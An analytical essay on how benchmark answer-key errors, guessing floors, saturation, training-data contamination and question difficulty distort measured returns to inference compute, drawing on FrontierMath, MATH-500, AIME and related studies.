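Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate originally ranged from 7% to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The corrections raised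 scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Such errors can leave the ranking of models unchanged because every model is tested on the same faulty problems. But they can distort comparisons between domains, since a mathematics benchmark and a medical one can have very different error rates.

If errors and guessing affect all questions alike, the measured score is

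measured score = f + (c − f) × true score,

where c is the ceiling and f the floor. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and a correct model always loses those points, so c = 90% and f = 0. A model whose true score rises from 90% to 99% will appear to go from 81% to 89.1%. The gain in percentage points is only a tenth too small, at 8.1 instead of 9. But the model has really removed 90% of its errors, and the measured scores show a reduction of 43%. In log-odds the gain shrinks from 2.4 to 0.65. The scales that are supposed to correct for a ceiling are thus very sensitive to an error about where it is.

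Grading errors also lower the ceiling. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. If such a judge wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, a perfect model would score 95%.

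The same judge also graded HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which scores stayed flat with more tokens even though the median was only 0.38 out of 1. However, the highest attainable score may be below 1, which would leave less room for improvement.

A high score limits how low the ceiling can be. The best model that Akhtar and colleagues list for MATH-500 scored 99.2%, so unless it had memorised wrong answers, at most a handful of the 500 questions can have keys that a good model fails to match. On GPQA Diamond their best score is 87.7%, and they record no known faults in the benchmark. The absence of recorded faults is weaker evidence than an audit, as FrontierMath's history shows, and it doesn't settle how much of the remaining 12 points a better model could gain.

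### The guessing floor

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75k. When k rises from 20% to 40%, the score rises by only 15 points, from 40% to 55%, and the log-odds of the score rise by 0.61, compared with 0.98 for k. On an open-answer benchmark in another domain, the same improvement would raise the score by the full 20 points.

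A researcher can reverse this calculation, but the real floor may be higher than 25%. Akhtar and colleagues cite work in which models learned to pick the right option on multiple-choice benchmarks without reading the question.

The floor also rises with the number of attempts. If a checker accepts the first correct answer, a model that guesses at random ten times will solve 94% of four-option questions, and its curve would look like a large gain from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues, who let models submit answers repeatedly, removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A faulty judge can have a similar effect on open questions. If it accepts 3% of wrong answers independently, a model that is always wrong will pass 26% of questions within ten attempts.

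### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by how closely the leading models' scores cluster. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ on a benchmark with n questions, and compare the gap with its statistical uncertainty:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. This gap of 1.0 percentage point is 0.30 times the standard error of 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam has a gap of 11.4 points and an index of 0.22.

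Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those are at 0.9 or above. The saturated share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but this trend is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four benchmarks were private.

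The exact count of saturated benchmarks deserves little weight. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Dividing by n would give MATH-500 an index of 0.14, but the gap between first and fifth place would still not be statistically significant. Across the 60 benchmarks, dividing by n largely preserves the saturation ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation categories.

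A high index can also mislead in comparisons of test-time scaling, because it doesn't require high scores. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid leaked questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since the models have similar scores but aren't necessarily near the maximum. A model on such a benchmark might still gain a lot from extra compute. The index measures whether a test separates models from one another, but a scaling curve depends on how much room one model has left to improve.

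Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the index to ask whether different kinds of task have different ceilings. He took the code, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from Akhtar and colleagues' data and added seven writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all have near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one are highly saturated. The question-answering results are mixed. Natural Questions and QuAC, whose questions are more ambiguous, are highly saturated even though their top scores are well short of perfect.

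Majumdar explains this with a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt can resolve:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part that the prompt removes. For a well-posed mathematics problem R* = 1, but for a story R* is below 1 because the prompt does not determine which story a reader will like best. He proves that no model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or compute. Search tools and extra documents can raise the ceiling by adding information, but no amount of information can raise it to 1 when the best output depends on taste.

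The theorem makes it plausible that ceilings differ by domain, but the benchmark scores are only weak evidence that they do. Judges who rarely give a story full marks would produce the same pattern, as would a group of leading models with similar weaknesses. For comparing returns to compute, the possibility that ceilings differ matters more than the explanation for the scores. A score of 80% in writing could be as close to its ceiling as 98% in mathematics, in which case a researcher who assumes that both ceilings are 100% will misjudge how much room is left.

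### FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 94%

Benchmark scores can rise from floor to ceiling quickly. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, every model scored below 2%, according to Digital Applied (2026). In early 2025 OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI reported 11%, as a commenter pointed out under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Digital Applied reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached about 88% on the hardest tier of the corrected version. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September.

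These figures come from different versions and tiers of the benchmark, so they are not a strict time series, but the overall change is far larger than those differences could explain. The table's last column shows how many percentage points an increase of 1 in log-odds would have added at each stage.

| Date | Reported score | Gain from 1 unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | below 2% | at most 3 points |
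| Early 2025 | 11% or 32% | 14 or 24 points |
| June 2026 | about 88% (hardest tier) | 7 points |
| September 2026 | 94% | 4 points |

If the return to compute had stayed constant in log-odds, a researcher using percentage points would have found that compute hardly helped in mathematics in 2024, helped a great deal in 2025 and hardly helped in late 2026. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in tokens raised FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 points for models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A model already scoring 94% could gain at most 6 points, however well it used the extra tokens.

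Much harder tests exist in the same domain. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To score, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

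A flat curve near 94% on FrontierMath would therefore not show whether more compute helps with problems like these. A flat curve near 3% on the Erdős problems would also be hard to interpret, because solutions might need far more compute than the test allowed. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. Mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, so at least those 17 were solvable.

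## Contamination of benchmarks by training data

Developers train language models on text from across the internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. Contamination is the presence of this test material in a model's training data. It raises the model's score and either increases or reduces the improvement from extra inference compute.

### Answers a model knows at any budget

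Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a benchmark's problems and gives them correctly however little compute it uses. If the memorised problems are a random sample of the benchmark, then

measured score = m + (1 − m) × true score,

where the true score is what the model would get without the leak. The memorised share adds the same amount at every budget, so

measured gain = (1 − m) × true gain.

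Suppose extra compute raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on problems it has not memorised. If the model has memorised 30% of a benchmark and always solves those problems, its measured score rises from 58% to 72%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20. If an uncontaminated benchmark in another domain showed the full 20-point gain, extra compute would wrongly appear to help more in that domain.

Memorised answers set a minimum score, as guessing does on multiple-choice questions, and their effect on the measured gain again depends on the scale. In this example, the gain in log-odds falls from 0.81 to 0.62, but the share of errors removed stays at one third because memorisation reduces the errors at both budgets by the same factor.

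The leaked problems may not be a random sample, though. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, a model solves 40 at a low budget, another 20 only at a high budget, and the other 40 at neither. If 30 of the unsolved problems leak and the model then solves them at both budgets, it scores 70% at the low budget and 90% at the high one, so the gain is still 20 points. If the 30 leaked problems instead include the 20 that need the high budget, the gain disappears.

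### Answers that surface only with more compute

A model may also remember an answer faintly and produce it in only a few attempts out of many. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures memorisation by how many times a user must query a model before it is likely to reproduce a training text. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts n needed to succeed at least once with probability P is

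n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q),

as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out. With q = 1%, it takes 230 attempts to reach 90%.

Pass@k depends only on a model's chance of solving each problem per attempt, so a coverage curve looks the same whether a 1% chance of success comes from memory or from reasoning. If a model always solves 40% of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest without recalling answers, its true coverage curve is flat. But if it has a 2% chance per attempt of recalling the answer to each of 30% of the remaining problems, coverage rises from about 40% with one attempt to 56% with 100.

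Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that random sampling can weaken a model's recall of memorized test answers. They trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With about 100 copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum when the models always chose the most probable next token. When the models instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities (a sampling temperature of 1), the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with a factor of about two for models that had seen ten copies or fewer.

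Repeated attempts need random sampling, since identical answers would be useless. An answer that a model always gives in a single-attempt test can therefore become rare in a pass@k test, where it adds to the apparent return to compute. Random sampling harmed long solutions most, so this effect may be larger in subjects with long worked solutions than in those with one-line answers.

Longer reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each factual question with reasoning on and off, and the advantage in coverage from reasoning often widened with more attempts. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more than simple ones, which suggests that the gains came from better recall rather than more deduction. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped most in hard cases such as rare facts. It might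 similarly help a model recall a test question that appeared only once or twice in its training data. The evidence for this is indirect, because both experiments used ordinary facts rather than leaked test questions.

### Signs of leaks in mathematics benchmarks

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and having them complete the rest. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table shows how often two models completed problems word for word.

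| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after both models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%.

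Within a single domain, Qwen's exposure thus ranges from almost none of a benchmark to more than half. Age does not fully explain the differences, since Minerva Math has been public since 2022 and Qwen could complete almost none of it.

The 54% figure is not a measurement of m in the formula, because Qwen usually wrote out a chain of reasoning after completing a question and may have worked out some of the answers. But if m were about half, MATH-500 would show only half of this model's true return to compute.

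Contamination had already misled researchers about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. Several teams had found that this training raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably helped Qwen. They concluded that training with random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

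### Old exams and new ones

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on 933 AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 with scores on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Every model did worse on the new exam. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 40% to 1%, and five reasoning models fell by 7% to 30%, with OpenAI's o1 falling the least.

The drop could partly reflect difficulty, since the 2025 exam may be harder than the average of the previous four decades. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) corrected for this using human results. They assumed that a model matching a given percentile of contestants in 2025 should match the same percentile in 2024. Many models beat that prediction on AIME 2024 by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

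This is better evidence of contamination than the raw drop. But it still relies on the assumption that the two exams differ in difficulty by the same amount for models as for people, and difficulty for people only loosely matches difficulty for models.

Leaked test problems cannot account for most of what models can do in mathematics. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and 74% on questions from recent research papers, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team's later report. Problems this new are much less likely to have leaked into training data.

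The same report is relevant to the steepest curve in DeepSeek's results, which is for MathArena Apex. Apex consists of 12 problems from 2025 competitions, chosen because no model the MathArena team tested in August 2025 could solve them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dates from 2026, so its training data could include the solutions. I know of no evidence that it does, but partly memorized solutions could produce a steep curve just as reasoning could.

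### Why exposure differs between domains

The number of copies in the training data seems to matter a great deal. In the experiment with MATH, up to ten copies of the test set barely changed scores, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect of a leak. Well-known exam questions probably appear online many times, often with worked solutions, while other kinds of test are much less exposed:

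- A program can generate new puzzles on demand, as it does for the scheduling, maze and route-planning tasks that Balachandran and colleagues used.
- The makers of private tests such as FrontierMath keep most of the questions to themselves.
- Live benchmarks use questions from new competitions or papers, which are clean at first and become exposed as they age.

A comparison between old AIME exams and generated scheduling puzzles sets a test exposed to training data contamination against one that is not. The comparison will understate the benefit of extra compute in mathematics if models have firmly memorised many of the exam answers, but may overstate it if they have memorised those answers only partially.

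The same exposure to benchmarks can raise scores by different amounts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks. The contaminated version scored 18 points higher on AIME 2025, 11 points higher on AIME 2024 and no higher on AMC 2023. The formula for memorised answers gives m values of about 23%, 15% and zero for these differences.

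Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four values, and the right choice depends on private information that a model cannot work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared accuracy on the same task with and without exposure. Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.2 points on SQL database queries and 7.2 on Python, but raised Gemma 4 31B's by 10.7 points on SQL and 4.3 on Python. Some of this variation may come from the sampling temperature and the strength of the added training, which differed between the four cases.

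### What the checks can show

Testing a model on questions written after its training is the most direct way to rule out leaks, but a new question is not always original. Balunovic and colleagues found eight AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, though most were easy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that some Wikipedia text dated after a model's training cutoff also contains older passages. New questions may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, so a lower score on them does not by itself measure contamination.

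Researchers can reword a question or change its numbers and check whether the score drops. These altered copies stay closer to the original in difficulty. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, contaminated models' scores fell to almost zero on both kinds of copy, as low as those of models not trained on the test. But in Singh's experiment, rewording barely changed the effect of exposure, which was still 3.2 to 10.3 points.

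The two results are consistent if the models had memorised different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had learned whole texts word for word, while Singh's had learned which value belonged to which task, which did not change in the reworded versions. An unchanged score on altered copies therefore does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. According to the review in *Test of Time* (2025), studies consistently find that models do worse on altered questions. These lower scores do not prove memorisation either, because fragile reasoning or harder wording could also cause them.

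Generating test problems with a program avoids leaks of specific answers and lets researchers set their difficulty. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, for example, have between 1 and 20 steps. But a model may have trained on the same type of problem. The method also only suits subjects where a program can work out the answer, so it is easier to build an uncontaminated test in arithmetic or scheduling than in medicine.

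Private questions can cover any subject, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Balunovic and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's makers may give some developers access. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead compares results across benchmarks to find scores that jump after a benchmark's release. Such a jump could come from leaked answers or from training on similar tasks.

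Web search can also leak answers during the test. MathArena turns search off for its research questions because the answers are in public papers. With search on, a larger compute budget would give a model more chances to find those answers, which would make the scaling curve steeper.

### Scaling curves on clean and exposed questions

Almost all of this evidence concerns scores at a single compute budget. No published study appears to compare full scaling curves for the same questions with and without exposure. Curves on new questions show that compute can help without leaks. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's coverage on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

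We cannot tell from a single score which way contamination bends the curve. For example, exposure raised Gemma's accuracy on SQL from 25%, the level of random guessing, to 35.7%. The model may have firmly memorised about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. If so, a majority vote over many attempts would stay at 35.7%, and the curve would be flat.

The other possibility is that exposure raised the chance of a correct answer to 35.7% on every question, with the wrong options equally likely. The correct option would then be the most likely answer to each question, and a vote over 100 attempts would be right roughly 90% of the time. Both cases have the same single-attempt score, but extra compute appears to help a great deal in this case and does nothing in the first.

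## Returns to compute at each level of difficulty within one domain

Returns to inference compute can vary widely even within a single domain. In one experiment with Qwen3-32B, the same method added 1.6 percentage points on one mathematics competition and 13.8 on another.

### Choosing a strategy for each level of difficulty

Several later studies build on the analysis by Snell and colleagues, who tested a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, on 500 questions from MATH. They expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is in the reasoning, as in competition mathematics. They also wanted a benchmark on which their model would score neither near zero nor near the maximum. These choices suit a study of how compute helps, but they mean the results come from a part of the scaling curve where returns are likely to be high.

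Their goal was to find the best way of spending a fixed budget on each question. For a question q and a budget of N generated answers, the compute-optimal choice is

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of Pr(y = y*(q)), with y drawn from Target(θ, N, q).

Here θ is a way of using the compute budget, such as a split between revisions and fresh attempts. Target is the resulting distribution of final answers, and y*(q) is the correct answer. The formula gives the θ with the highest chance of producing a correct answer.

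Nobody knows the best θ for a new question in advance, so Snell and colleagues chose one for each level of difficulty:

1. Sort the questions into five equal groups by the model's pass rate over 2,048 answers each.
2. Split each group into two halves.
3. Run every strategy on one half and note which does best at each budget.
4. Apply that strategy to the other half and record its accuracy. Then swap the halves and average the two results.

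The data are split because the strategy that scores highest on a set of questions has probably had some luck on them. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (Bae, 2026) measured this kind of luck in neural networks that search for short routes. When the same samples were used both to allocate attempts and to score the result, the gain appeared to be 2.2% to 2.6%, but an exact calculation later put it at 1.1% to 1.6%. Splitting the samples gave estimates of only 0.2% to 0.5%, and Bae at first concluded that there was no detectable gain, then withdrew that conclusion in a November 2026 correction. Splitting therefore replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size.

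### What helped on easy, middling and hard questions

Snell and colleagues trained a verifier that scores each step of a solution. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete answers, and the one with the highest total score is selected. Beam search uses the verifier before the answers are complete. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps, keeps the 4 with the best scores, and writes 4 continuations of each. It repeats this for up to 40 rounds.

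Over the whole benchmark, beam search and best-of-N performed about equally well at large budgets, but this average combined opposite trends. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

The decline on easy questions probably comes from errors in the verifier. A stronger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and some of the solutions it found repeated empty steps or ended after only one or two steps. On easy questions, the model's first answer is usually correct, so the search can fix few answers and could replace many correct ones with wrong ones.

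Revision also worked differently across the groups. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to revise its answers, and the revised model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they used a vote or the verifier to pick the best answer from each chain of revisions. With a budget of 128 answers, the model did best on easy questions when it used the whole budget for successive revisions. On harder questions, it did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, presumably because a bad first approach is not worth refining.

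Choosing the best strategy for each difficulty group cut compute by a factor of up to four. In search, 16 answers per question nearly matched best-of-N with 64, and in revision, 64 answers beat best-of-N with 256. These savings exclude the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question. Measuring difficulty by the verifier's average score instead of the pass rate removes the need for an answer key but still uses the same 2,048 answers. A user could therefore save up to a factor of four only if difficulty could be estimated accurately with little compute.

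### More inference or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether the extra compute would be better spent on training a larger model. A model with P parameters takes about 6 × P × D operations to train on D tokens, and about 2 × P × T operations to generate T tokens. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

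M + 3 × (M − 1) × D/T.

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compares PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger that answers each question once. When total training and inference compute is equal for both models, the smaller one can use about 258 times its normal inference compute if developers expect to generate 0.16 tokens for every training token, but only about 16 times if they expect to generate 22.

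On the three easier groups of questions, the small model with extra inference usually beat the larger model, especially when the expected amount of inference was low. The larger model usually won on the hardest questions. Inference compute could replace training compute only where the small model already had a non-negligible chance of success. The experiment dates from 2024 and used a model that needed special training to revise its work, so the exact boundary between the groups will have moved since.

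### Equal groups or fixed thresholds

Sorting questions into five equal groups makes "hard" relative to the other questions in the set. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a pass rate above 80% on 76.2% of MATH-500. If those questions were split into five equal groups by pass rate, three groups and most of a fourth would be above 80%. The model would already get every question in the "medium" group right more than 80% of the time, so a flat curve there would be weak evidence about returns to compute at medium difficulty.

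Liu and colleagues instead use fixed thresholds, classing questions as easy if the pass rate is at least 50%, medium if it is between 10% and 50%, and hard if it is below 10%. These thresholds are the same for every model, which makes them more useful for comparisons, but some groups can become very small. For this model, at most 119 of the 500 questions have a pass rate below 80%.

With these thresholds, the best method depended on the size of the model as well as the difficulty of the question:

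- Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found.
- Between 7 and 32 billion, a search divided into independent branches did well on easy and medium problems, and ordinary beam search was better on hard ones.
- At 72 billion, best-of-N was the best method at every level.

The choice of verifier also mattered. With some verifiers, search on MATH-500 did worse than majority vote. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that verifiers trained on other models' output often misjudge unfamiliar answers. So difficulty alone does not determine which method works, even within one benchmark.

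### False gains from noisy groups

Wherever a researcher draws the boundaries between difficulty groups, each group's baseline should come from different runs than the ones used to define the group. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 30% on every question, and a researcher runs it four times on each question and labels the question hard if all four attempts fail. About 24% of the questions will be labeled hard, with a measured baseline of 0%. New attempts at the same budget would average 30% on those questions. Comparing them with the original baseline would show a gain of 30 percentage points, even though the model had not improved.

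Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also creates false losses at the other end, since questions with four lucky successes can only get worse. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) documents such losses on SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with and without packaged instructions called skills. Adding a skill seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points on tasks where agents without one had succeeded at least 80% of the time. In runs that weren't used to select those tasks, the average drop was 0.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

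*Beyond the Mean* (2026) finds that, in two comparisons between models, accuracy mostly rose on questions where it started low and mostly fell on questions where it started high. But Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Although regression to the mean may explain part of the gain on the hardest questions, it affects questions in the same way whatever their subject, so it does not explain this reversal between domains.

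Two straightforward remedies are to use so many runs that noise hardly matters, or to measure again after sorting. With 2,048 answers per question, the standard error of Snell and colleagues' pass rates is at most 1.1 percentage points. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a study that used the second remedy. Researchers tested 10,999 MATH problems with eight attempts each and kept 1,163 with solve rates near 50%. They then discarded the first results and measured the chosen problems again with 128 attempts each. Some problems turned out to be easier or harder than intended, but this could not create a false improvement, because the final comparison didn't use the noisy first measurement.

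### When to give up on a problem

The formula for the value of one more attempt implies that a fixed budget of independent attempts should go mainly to problems of intermediate difficulty. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae shows that giving hard problems more compute is often a mistake, even if they benefit from it.

The table compares three ways to divide 48 attempts in advance among three problems with pass rates p of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001: an equal split, a split in proportion to the failure rate 1 − p, and the best possible split.

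| Pass rate | Equal split | In proportion to failure rate | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 attempts | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 16 attempts | 18 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 16 attempts | 20 | 0 |
| **Expected problems solved** | **1.83** | **1.87** | **1.98** |

Twenty attempts at the hardest problem have only a 2% chance of solving it, and they would help far more on the middle problem. The best allocation therefore follows an inverted U as difficulty increases, with few attempts on easy problems, many on moderately hard ones and none on the hardest.

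In general, let r = −ln(1 − p). The best number of attempts is approximately

k* = max(0, ln(r/λ) / r),

where λ is a constant that makes the total match the budget. A problem gets nothing if r is at or below λ. Above that point, the number of attempts first rises as problems get easier, peaks at r = eλ, and then falls.

A larger budget lowers λ and moves the peak towards harder problems. Of 3,000 attempts at the same three problems, more than 2,900 should go to the hardest. Whether a problem is worth attempting depends on the budget as well as the model, and a problem that seems hopeless on a small budget can be the best use of compute on a larger one.

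Using stored samples, Bae tested rules that give harder problems more attempts, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Without the cap, that means 5 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, 29 at 0.1 and nearly 3,000 at 0.001. The last two columns of the next table show each rule's gain over an equal split as a share of the best possible gain.

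| Model and benchmark | Average pass rate | Best possible gain | 95% target rule | In proportion to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% | −1% |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | 2.1% | 4.8 points | 1% | −1% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% | 61% |
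| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% | 71% |

On MATH alone, the share captured by the target rule ranges from 0% to 74%, depending on the model. The rule works as poorly for Pythia on MATH as it does for Llama-3-8B on CodeContests, which suggests that the differences come from pass rates rather than from the domain. A researcher who tested only Llama on both benchmarks might instead conclude that the rule works for mathematics but not for programming.

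The average pass rate multiplied by the average number of attempts roughly indicates how well the target rule will work. The rule captured at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No test had a product between 1.5 and 4. Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference compute and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. Such a rule is close to optimal in most of these papers' easier settings, so the reported gains may well be real, but the same rules would fail on harder problems.

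If a checker can confirm success, solved problems need no more attempts, and the choice is which unsolved problem to try next. Bae found that, without information about the individual problems, no policy does better than trying the unsolved ones in turn. Using pass rates from a related model to choose problems raised the share that Pythia-1.4B solved on MATH from 14% to 27%.

Judging difficulty from the text of a problem worked much less well. Ratings by Gemini and Claude had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B but less than 0.4 with those of Pythia-1.4B. It is apparently difficult to tell from a question alone how hard it will be for a weak model. A general-purpose difficulty label can therefore be a poor guide to where compute will help a particular model.

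### Later results by difficulty

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They grouped the questions by the model's success rate over 20 answers to each, with boundaries at 25% and 75%. They averaged the results over methods such as voting, debate between copies of the model, and layers of copies that combine one another's answers.

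| Inference compute | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5 times as much | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 times as much | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| **Total gain** | **2.2 points** | **8.5 points** | **9.0 points** |
| **Errors removed** | **39%** | **18%** | **10%** |

The hard questions gained the most in percentage points, but the order reverses when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. The hard group's lead over the medium group is also too small to support a firm conclusion. The hard group's starting score of 8.4% is slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing with ten options, so the model may have initially done no better than guessing on many of these questions.

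Some of the hard group's gain could also be regression to the mean. If true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, questions answered correctly in fewer than a quarter of 20 runs would average 10% in those runs but 13.6% in new ones. If the 8.4% baseline comes from the same runs that defined the groups, a few of the 9 points may therefore not come from added compute.

Such an error would appear at the switch from the baseline to new runs, so the later part of the curve is more trustworthy. Between 1–5 times and 15–20 times the original compute, the easy group gained 1.0 point, the medium group 2.9 and the hard group 3.8. So extra compute probably did help on the hard questions, though Wunderlich and colleagues used different mixtures of methods at different budgets. The three groups may also differ in their mix of subjects, a problem that a benchmark from one domain would avoid.

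*SCALE* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers only competition mathematics. In its method, the model breaks a problem into parts, rates how hard each part is, and reasons at length only about the hard ones. The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for Qwen3-32B. The AMC is a preliminary competition, and its top contestants go on to the AIME.

| Competition | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Increase in tokens | Gain in log-odds |
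|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 96.9% | 98.4% | 1.6 | 2.2-fold | 0.71 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 82.9% | 9.6 | 3.5-fold | 0.57 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.5% | 71.3% | 13.8 | 3.9-fold | 0.61 |

The method appears to help nearly nine times as much on AIME 2025 as on the AMC when gains are measured in percentage points, but the gains in log-odds are close to equal, and the gain on the AMC took fewer extra tokens. The high starting score on the AMC is enough to explain the percentage-point gap. The AMC figure is imprecise, however, because it depends on a small number of wrong answers.

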